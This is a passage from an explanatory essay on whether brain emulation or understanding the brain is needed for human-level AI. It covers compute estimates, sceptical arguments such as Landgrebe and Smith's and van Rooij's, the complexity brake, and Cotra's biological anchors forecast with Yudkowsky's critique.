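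Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, at a cost of about $100 million. If that succeeds, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But Schons says the costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation as late as the 2090s. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away. These forecasts come from people who want the field to succeed, and even they don't expect a human emulation in the next few years.

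AI could bring those dates forward. It has already made proofreading much cheaper, and it might help design experiments or work out the rules that connect a neuron's structure to its behaviour. But Schons doubts that it will speed everything up equally. Tissue takes time to preserve, stain and expand, animals take time to grow, and technicians need years of practice. If such laboratory work makes up half of a twenty-year project, an AI that did everything else instantly would still leave ten years of work.

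## Is there a reason of principle why computers could not match the brain?

Kelly thinks that even if neuroscientists produced a complete description of a human brain, a computer couldn't use it to think as a person does, at least not at a useful speed. Other sceptics argue that mathematics can't capture a brain well enough, that no machine could learn human behaviour from examples, or that thinking requires a body. If any of these arguments were right, mapping neurons faster wouldn't help.

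### Does thinking need the right material?

People who expect computers to think often appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing arrived at separately in 1936. The thesis is that a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Hassabis compared to the brain, can carry out every step-by-step procedure, such as long division, that a person could follow with pencil and paper and without insight. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that the thesis was originally about computation by humans.

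The Church-Turing thesis isn't about brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, recent writers on the philosophy of mind are particularly prone to misunderstand it. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that it "does nothing to support" the view that mental abilities are computations. Whether a computer could simulate a brain depends in particular on whether the brain processes that matter follow rules that a computer can calculate accurately enough. John Searle thought they do, although he denied that running a program is enough for understanding. Searle (2002) writes that the answer to whether a computer could simulate the brain's operations is "obviously" yes.

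On The Technium, Kelly also accepts that any general-purpose computer could emulate human thought "as long as you ignore time" and the limits of memory. But real computers have limited time and memory, and thinking too slowly can be fatal. Kelly concludes that two very different machines can't think in equivalent ways in real time, and that very human-like thought needs "very human-like wet tissue". Growing such tissue would be expensive, and the closer it came to a real brain, the more sensible it would be to make a human instead, which takes nine months.

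Kelly is right that the Church-Turing thesis has nothing to do with speed. The extended Church-Turing thesis does cover speed. It holds that any realistic computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a job of n steps might take n² or n³ steps on the other machine, but not 2ⁿ. The slowdown is often much smaller. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine with a slowdown that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a billion steps, that is a factor of about 30, times a constant that depends on the machine being simulated.

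Ordinary computers seem to need exponentially longer than quantum computers to solve some problems. If the brain relies on quantum computation, as Hameroff and Penrose suggested, an ordinary computer might therefore be unable to match it in practice. But most physicists doubt that the delicate quantum states this requires could last long enough in warm, wet tissue. If they could, engineers could try to build a quantum computer that used them too.

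If the brain isn't an exception, a different material makes thinking slower by some factor, and a fast enough machine can make up for it. This is how old video games run on modern phones. The phone's chip is very different from the original console's, and imitating the console wastes a lot of work, but the phone is fast enough to run the game at full speed anyway. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip goes through more than a billion cycles a second. Kelly's argument therefore depends on how much computation a brain does.

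### How much computing power does a brain need?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to do what the brain does. He based this on computer models of a few brain regions, such as those used in hearing, and scaled up. The most thorough estimate is a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith measures computing speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is something like adding or multiplying two numbers. He compares four methods:

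- **Counting the brain's mechanisms.** The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. If imitating what a synapse and its neuron do with each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- **Scaling up from a part.** The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job of detecting edges and movement with about 10^9 calculations a second. A brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as a retina, which gives nearly 10^14 for the whole brain.
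- **Looking for a physical limit.** Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, this also limits how many operations it can do.
- **Measuring communication.** This method compares how much information brains and computers can move around internally. Carlsmith considers it the least developed of the four.

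He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that matching it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He adds that this assumes the right software, which may be very hard to write.

Copying the brain's inner workings could take much more computing power. In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, the estimates for different levels of detail differ by a factor of more than 10^20. The table compares them with Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many AI companies have used. It can do about 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that AI models need.

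| What the computer reproduces | FLOP/s | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's abilities, by any method (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | 1 |
| The function of each brain region (Kurzweil) | 10^16 | 10 |
| A network of simple firing neurons (roadmap) | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| The electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts (roadmap) | 10^22 | 10 million |
| The chemistry inside each neuron (roadmap) | 10^25 | 10 billion |
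| Every single molecule (roadmap) | 10^43 | 10^28 |

The largest AI clusters of 2026 have the computing power of roughly a million H100s or more, or about 10^21 FLOP/s. On paper, that is more than enough for the first three rows and about a tenth of what the fourth requires. No computer anyone can imagine building could meet the requirement in the last row.

Sceptics sometimes cite a 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London as evidence that such estimates are too low. They trained an artificial neural network to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. The network needed five to eight layers to imitate the model neuron well. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. So a real neuron can do far more than one of the simple units in an AI model.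 Using a network like theirs for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take something like 10^21 FLOP/s, about the capacity of one of the largest computing clusters.

That figure is probably higher than necessary. The researchers were looking for a network that worked and weren't trying to minimize computation, and a brain may not need every neuron to fire at exactly the right millisecond. Their network also runs much faster than the detailed model it imitates, so using such networks could reduce the computation needed for detailed simulations.

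Memory is less of an obstacle than Kelly suggests. If each synapse takes four bytes to describe, a brain needs 0.4 to 4 petabytes, which would fit in the memory of 5,000 to 50,000 H100s. Moving the data is harder, and is part of "the physical reality of computation" that Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, says debates about AGI often leave out. A chip reaches its top speed only if the numbers it needs arrive in time, and in a brain simulation thousands of chips must constantly exchange signals. Scientific simulations also tend to use more precise arithmetic, which an H100 does about 15 times more slowly. Even with simple neurons, the Fudan team's simulation ran far more slowly than a real brain.

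Kelly's point about cost is stronger. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. If thinking depends on fine biological detail, emulating one person could take the output of a large power station. But a single H100 would be enough to match a brain if Carlsmith's central estimate is right and someone can write the software. It also takes longer than nine months to produce a human who can do a job, and you can't copy an experienced engineer as you can software.

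### Is the brain too complex for mathematics?

Faster computers won't help if nobody can write down the right equations. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody ever will. Rapaport's review of the book, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), sets out their argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. The human brain is a complex system.
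2. Mathematics can't model complex systems well enough to predict what they will do.
3. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a model that predicts its behaviour.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the behaviour of a complex system depends on more than its last step or two, and that averaging over its past loses information that matters. They add that approximations fail because their errors grow exponentially. For example, if an error of 0.1 per cent doubles every day, it passes 100 per cent on the tenth day. Such error growth is one reason nobody can forecast the weather on a particular afternoon three months away.

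It may well be impossible to predict a particular brain in this way. But a weather model that has diverged from the real weather still produces plausible weather, with storms and sunny spells in the right seasons. Similarly, a slightly inaccurate copy of an engineer's brain might soon be thinking about different things from the original, just as the engineer would have if the phone had rung that morning, but it could still be as good at engineering. Rapaport, crediting his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro, makes the related point that there is no standard human brain to copy, only a range of human abilities, and an AGI just has to get within that range.

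Landgrebe and Smith set a much higher standard. They want self-driving cars to have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", and Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either. He also argues that no thinker could work with a perfect model of the world. All models leave things out, and a mind whose models didn't would be overwhelmed by detail. A hot-air balloonist, for example, would gain nothing from knowing where every atom of gas is.

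Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith never prove their second premise. They say that AGI is mathematically impossible in the strict sense, and compare this to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they show only that known methods don't work. They rely on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no future method could work, and say that such a method would require discoveries more far-reaching than calculus. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith cite a textbook on complex systems that takes the opposite view and calls such systems "algorithmic".

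They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison doesn't work, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, whereas physical objects with human-level intelligence already exist.

Part of the book's argument doesn't depend on emulating brains and is more relevant to today's AI. A system that learns from data needs examples that resemble what it will face later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human conversation changes too much for this, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a network to respond appropriately in every conversation. They also say that mastering language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Their book is dated 2023, and two years later GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that fooling a judge for a few minutes isn't mastery, and Rapaport himself thought the chatbots of 2023 only seemed to understand. Still,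 language models have coped with unfamiliar conversations much better than the argument implies they would.

### Turing's thousand years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing pointed out how hard it can be to work out a system's rules by watching it. He had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the answer for a number they hadn't tried. Trying every number, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years. Turing suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time to work out such a machine's rules, but thought even that wouldn't be enough.

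Some later writers call this "Turing's wager" and argue that if nobody can work out a short program from its behaviour, nobody will work out a brain. Similarly, Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes proofs by Patricia Rich and colleagues that it is intractable, even for an idealised scientist, to find an explanation of limited length that fits a set of observed behaviour. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, argues that complexity may be one reason neuroscientists have found so few reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour.

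Turing was making a different point, in answer to people who said that humans can't be machines because no set of rules governs what we do. His program followed strict rules that an observer would never find, so our failure to find rules for human behaviour doesn't show that there aren't any. Neuroscientists can also open the brain and examine its parts, as well as watch behaviour. And Turing wrote his program without inferring it from anything. He expected engineers to build a thinking machine by making a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

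### A proof that AGI is out of reach?

Engineers now build AI by teaching it from examples. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that this method can't produce human-like or human-level AI in any realistic time. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so they don't think AGI is impossible in principle. They argue that learning it is intractable, meaning that the work grows faster than any polynomial as the problem gets bigger. For a problem of size 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish 100² steps almost at once, but would need about 40 trillion years to finish 2^100 steps.

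They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has flawless data and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each piece of data pairs a situation, described by n bits, with something that a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin that mustn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. For example, if five out of a hundred possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and a program that managed 6 per cent could be good enough. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

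The proof uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable. You receive strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. You could run it on the labelled strings several times and test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best one clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, it probably doesn't. That would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so no such method can exist. (This assumes, as nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.)

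Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is nothing like a human mind. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, and say that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because assembling the pieces would be intractable too.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the argument. Hirahara's strings and labels can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, so Dr Ingenia's method can solve his problem only if it works on data from all such sources, not just on data about people. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method can learn from all of them, which computer scientists had known in some form since the 1980s. Their proof leaves open whether a fast method could learn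 human behaviour.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the same proof to other tasks. The mathematics isn't specific to people, so it would also "prove" that no computer can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, though computers have been doing this since 2012. It would even "prove" that they can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Similarly, nobody knows a fast way to solve every Sudoku on grids of any size, but people solve the ones in newspapers every day.

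To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to show that data of that kind is hard to learn from. One idea is that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones like encryption, whose results are designed to be unpredictable. But people can't do much of that in their heads, and an AI doesn't need to guess the output of a secret code to match human abilities. A repaired proof would also have to deal with the built-in preferences that help some networks learn real data and make the No Free Lunch theorem less of a threat. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI can't be learned, which leaves open whether it can.

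Going from the theorem to AGI raises other problems. Dr Ingenia has to imitate people, while most definitions of AGI only require a machine to perform as well as people do. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is a poor imitation of a human player, because it often chooses moves that no human would. Developers also train models with reinforcement learning as well as examples of human behaviour, which gives them feedback on whether their solutions worked. Dr Ingenia never gets this feedback.

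The theorem's low standard also makes its conclusion look odd. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to beat chance even by the small margin required, but language models predict the next word of human writing far better than random guessing. They might answer that this is possible only in simple situations, and they argue that any AI that seems human-like hasn't had a hard enough test. Models do make some very unhuman mistakes. But if every success only shows that the test was too easy, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the researchers' view.

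A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either we exist because of an exponentially unlikely accident, or the standard assumption about hard problems is wrong. This counts against the broader claim by van Rooij and colleagues that *creating* human-level minds is intractable, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, so its success doesn't show that a company can do the same in a decade.

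### Does thinking need a body?

Kelly also argues that "we think with our whole bodies", pointing out that the gut has its own nervous system, which influences our decisions. On this view, a computer that copied only the brain would leave out part of the mind. Psychologists and philosophers call the broader idea embodiment.

Some of the best evidence for it comes from how minds develop. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in a striped drum. One kitten walked around, and its movements pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walkers developed normal depth perception. The riders didn't put out their paws when approaching a surface and walked over an apparent drop, so seeing alone hadn't taught them to use what they saw. They recovered after a few days of moving freely.

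The evidence that adults use their bodies to think is weaker. In a gambling experiment from 1997, Antoine Bechara and colleagues found that players began to sweat before they reached for a risky pack of cards, apparently before they knew which packs were risky. But in 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which packs were better by the time they chose well. In another well-known experiment, from 2002, people understood a sentence like "close the drawer" faster when they responded by moving their hand away from themselves. When 18 laboratories repeated a version of this experiment, they found practically no effect.

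People with severe physical disabilities are also evidence against a strong version of the claim. Some patients with locked-in syndrome can move only their eyes, yet they can reason, and Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking. Stephen Hawking, whom Chen and colleagues mention, did most of his work while almost completely paralysed. Both men grew up with working bodies, so their cases show only that an adult can think without moving much. But children with spinal muscular atrophy, many of whom never walk, usually have normal intelligence. These children still have senses and some movement, and nobody has studied a person who grew up with neither.

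Language models are the closest thing to a mind that developed without a body. The earliest ones learned from text alone and still picked up a great deal about the physical world. Today's models are weakest at judging positions and directions in pictures, as Held and Hein's experiment with kittens might lead us to expect. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 doubled its predecessor's score on such questions without a body, so having a body may be a good way to learn about space but not the only one.

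Even if thinking needs a body, engineers can connect a computer to a robot or to a simulated body, like those in the worm and fly models. Copying the gut's nervous system as well would add little computation, since it has a few hundred million neurons, less than 1 per cent as many as the brain. Simulating hormones, muscles and the outside world in detail would take more computation, and a robot has to learn in real time, while a language model can be trained on thousands of books in parallel. Needing a body could therefore make AGI slower and more expensive to build, especially if AGI has to include physical skills.

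## Does human-level AI require copying or understanding the brain?

Emulating a human brain will probably take decades. That delays AGI only if engineers have to copy a brain, or at least understand one, before they can build a machine that matches people. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that this is necessary, but Kelly never did.

### The complexity brake

Ray Kurzweil expected machines to surpass all human abilities by about 2045, based on the exponential growth of computing power. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) replied that a faster computer only runs today's software faster, and that smarter software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition".

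Allen and Greaves expected understanding of the brain to come slowly, because of what they called the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves thought this problem was especially severe for the brain. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually, so the brain gets harder to understand as we learn more about it.

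AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three ways to get the necessary software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would be slow. They argued that duplicating a brain would still require understanding it, because a scan has to come with knowledge of how the parts behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight. They rejected the route from scratch mainly because AI research didn't seem to be speeding up. AI Impacts objects that they measure neither the rate of progress nor the distance left, and without both, their claims that progress is slow and there is far to go don't rule out any particular date.

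The complexity brake isn't a law of nature either. The economist Arnold Kling sees it in cancer research and macroeconomics too, but a reader of his post, *The Complexity Brake*, replied that the world was hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Nobody knows whether someone will do the same for the study of thinking.

So far, neuroscience has gone much as Allen and Greaves expected. In 2010 Kurzweil predicted that within two decades people would understand the brain's basic operating principles. Myers (2010) complained in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that Kurzweil had given no good reason for any date. Most of the two decades have passed, and researchers still can't emulate a worm.

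### Is the brain simpler than it looks?

Kurzweil replied that evolution can't have refined every brain circuit individually, because the genome is too small to hold the instructions (quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

The arithmetic supports him. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. Kurzweil uses a much lower figure, 23 million bytes, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. Identifying one of its 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would fill about 460 terabytes, or roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

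Kurzweil concludes that most of the brain's structure must be repetitive. He thinks the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern-recognising units. In his view, the genome describes a process in which connections start out largely random and then organise themselves as the person encounters the world.

But Allen and Greaves said that both evolution and the environment refine circuits, and that the environment does so throughout life. The kittens that rode in baskets had normal genes but still couldn't judge depth. Kurzweil accepts that experience adds a great deal of information, but answers that AI systems can learn from it too.

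A short recipe can also be very hard to work out. The genome operates inside a cell, where thousands of kinds of protein fold and interact, and its 750 megabytes don't describe any of that. Turing's Manchester program was far shorter than a genome, yet he expected nobody to work out its rules from its outputs. So Kurzweil is right that a compact recipe for a learning brain exists, but we can't infer from that how long it will take to find.

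### Could a neuroscientist understand a computer chip?

Better microscopes could eventually fix a lack of data about the brain, but that may not be the only obstacle to understanding it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers already understand completely. Another team had photographed the chip and traced all 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. This "connectome" was accurate enough to simulate the chip running old video games.

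Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviour. First they disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only some of the games. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that a game may or may not need. A careless researcher could therefore mistake a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed for one dedicated to that game.

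The other methods were no more revealing:

- Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it.
- Averaged over a region, the chip's activity had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but they were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test for which parts influence which got some links right and missed an obvious one.
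- A method that boils thousands of signals down to a few did pick out the chip's clock, but not how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording had perfect data and still fell well short of what an engineering student knows about the chip. They caution that a brain is not a processor, that they used the methods naively, and that they only simulated the games starting up. They add that damaging the chip would have been more informative if they could have made it repeat a single operation. But the brain might well be harder to understand. Engineers divide a chip into modules and explain each in turn. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised that way.

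The study is good evidence for the complexity brake, but not for the claim that we must understand something before we can build it, because the simulated chip ran its games before Jonas and Kording had analysed anything. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) had already argued against Allen that scanning lets us simulate systems we don't understand. Simulation worked for the chip because engineers know exactly what one transistor does. Nobody knows that much about a neuron, so copying a brain still requires a lot of neuroscience, though perhaps not a theory of thought.

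Jonas and Kording also mention another kind of machine that researchers struggle to reverse-engineer, the artificial neural network. People had built those networks themselves.

### Aeroplanes and birds

The blog Cold Takes explains that you can get a computer to do a task in essentially two ways, by programming it with step-by-step instructions or by training it through trial and error. Allen and Greaves were right about programming, because nobody can write instructions for a skill they can't describe. But a language model learns to summarise a contract through training. Its developers wrote the program that adjusts its parameters, not the rules it uses to write the summary.

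People who expect AGI soon often point out, as Kelly does, that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But the Wright brothers built wings that twisted after Wilbur noticed that buzzards keep their balance by twisting their wingtips.

AI researchers have similarly taken ideas from the study of the brain. The idea of an artificial neuron came from biology, and the first networks that handled images well drew on research into how animals see. But most of the later inventions behind language models, including the transformer, came from engineering and mathematics. Some ideas from AI have also informed neuroscience. In 1988 Richard Sutton published a method for machines to learn from delayed rewards, and in 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow much the same rule.

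Sceptics can fairly reply that the Wrights had a clear test of success, whether the machine stayed in the air, and could measure a wing's lift in a wind tunnel. Intelligence has no single test like that. Aeroplanes also match birds only at some things. No airliner can land on a branch or get its energy from insects, and if the goal had been to do everything a bird does, engineers would still be working on it.

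The analogy therefore shows only that copying isn't always necessary. Better evidence is that engineers have trained models to surpass people at one mental task after another without having a theory of the brain. The sceptics' premise may still hold for the last few abilities, such as learning on the job for months. Perhaps training alone can't supply these, and engineers will have to find out how brains do it.

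### The learning algorithm without the wiring

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, holds a view between these two. He doubts that language models will reach AGI and expects the first AGI to work more like a brain. But he thinks engineers need only the brain's learning algorithm, which is much simpler than a brain that has finished learning.

Language models illustrate the difference between a learning algorithm and what it learns. The code that trains one might be a few thousand lines long, while the finished model has hundreds of billions of parameters that nobody can read. Someone who wanted to build another model would need the code but could ignore the parameters. Byrnes estimates that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, starts out with no useful knowledge and learns everything during life. The rest, mainly the brainstem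 and hypothalamus, contains the inborn drives that steer the learning. On this view, a connectome is mostly a record of what one person happened to learn, and the complexity that Allen and Greaves found daunting is largely irrelevant to building AGI.

Kurzweil's argument about the genome supports Byrnes's view better than Kurzweil's own, because whatever learning algorithm the brain uses must fit in the genome's 750 megabytes along with the instructions for the rest of the body. But neuroscientists dispute how much of the brain learns from scratch. Nobody has found the algorithm yet, and it could take until next year or until 2070.

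Others think we can learn even less from the brain. Its existence shows, as in Guerzhoy's argument from evolution, that a blind physical process can produce human-level intelligence, but not how hard that was. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, we would still find ourselves on one of those planets.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. People often treat her forecast as a forecast of AGI, which isn't quite the same thing. Epoch AI has published a summary of her method.

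First, Cotra asked how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods. She used six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it compares training to | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
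| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

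The lifetime anchor is the easiest to follow. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 a second performs 10^24 operations while growing up. Cotra's central estimate was 10,000 times higher, partly because the things people build are usually much less efficient than their natural counterparts.

The horizon in the three neural network anchors is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is clear at once for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for a model that runs a company. If every change takes that long to evaluate, training needs far more computation. Cotra considered the horizon the biggest uncertainty in the report.

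For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the total as 10^45 rather than 10^41.)

Second, she estimated when a developer could afford each of these amounts. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the GDP of the richest country.

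Third, Cotra combined the two to get a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. She gave 2050 as her median.

Cotra took one number from neuroscience, the brain's computing power, and assumed that ordinary training would produce human-level AI. Her forecast doesn't involve emulating a brain, so the objection that brains are too complicated to copy doesn't count against it.

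### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought that the number was worthless for predicting dates. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, starts with Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* used the brain's computing power to project human-level AI by about 2010. (Moravec later changed the date to 2040.)

Yudkowsky argues that a brain and an AI use computation in such different ways that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, how much computation AGI takes depends on what its designers know. It might take less than a brain uses if their methods are very good, but even as much as evolution used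 might not be enough if their methods are poor.

Cotra's defenders answered that she was setting an upper limit on when human-level AI would arrive. Training one giant model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, so if that would work by 2050, some cleverer approach would probably work sooner. Yudkowsky, who expected AGI earlier, could accept this and still say that the report's median was too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

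### What happened to the forecast

Six years later, Cotra's basic assumption has held up well. AI has improved largely through more computation and more efficient use of it, as Astral Codex Ten argued in February 2026. Her dates have been much less accurate, and in 2022 she moved her median estimate to about 2040.

Cotra's biggest mistake, which was unrelated to the brain, was underestimating the growth of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. Her model implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved by a factor of about 3 a year instead of 1.3. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on her estimate of algorithmic progress. She based it mostly on one paper about image recognition, then lowered the rate because she thought progress on a broader task would be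 harder.

By a rough calculation, the choice of growth rate shifts the forecast by about ten years. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If that number grows 3.6-fold a year, training runs would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 21 years, in 2041. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, they would reach it in about 11 years, in 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow down and gave weight to the higher anchors. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, gave 2030 when John Crox put in the measured growth rates.

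Astral Codex Ten is too generous in taking this as a sign that the method basically worked. The corrected date is close to what many people in the field already expected, but that doesn't make it right, and no one has yet tested the part of the method that came from biology. We know how fast effective compute has grown since 2020, but we won't know whether AGI takes 10^28 operations or 10^37 until somebody builds it.

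Yudkowsky's record is mixed as well. Astral Codex Ten says that the new paradigm he expected hasn't appeared, although some of his defenders think that models which reason at length before answering should count. But he argued that if the current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. He was right that 2050 looked too late for human-level AI, whether or not it requires a new paradigm.

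Some later forecasters have kept Cotra's calculations about computation but stopped basing them on the brain. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimates how much computation is needed by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. An advantage of this method is that researchers can check its predictions against new models every few months.

### Emulation as a fallback

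Including emulation in a forecast makes AGI more likely by a given date, because AGI arrives when the first route to it succeeds. Sceptics who argue from the difficulty of emulation that AGI is far off therefore also have to show that every other route is slow. Suppose training has a 50 per cent chance of producing AGI by 2050, and emulation has an independent 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 55 per cent. If emulation turns out to be hopeless, that chance falls only to 50 per cent.

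Emulation also gives a rough latest date for human-level AI. If every other approach fails, people could still copy the brain, which is known to work. Schons's forecasts put brain emulation between the late 2040s and the 2090s. This limit is soft because it assumes that computers can run a brain at an acceptable cost and that somebody keeps paying for the research after the other approaches have failed.

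Hardly anyone expects emulation to come first. A 2026 assessment concluded that a human brain emulation is very unlikely before AGI, which its author expected within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the research, the author estimated that emulation would take at least about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Software could then trace neurons almost for free, but tissue would still need weeks of chemical treatment, lab-grown neurons would take one to three months to mature, and somebody would have to test the method on a mouse before scanning a person.

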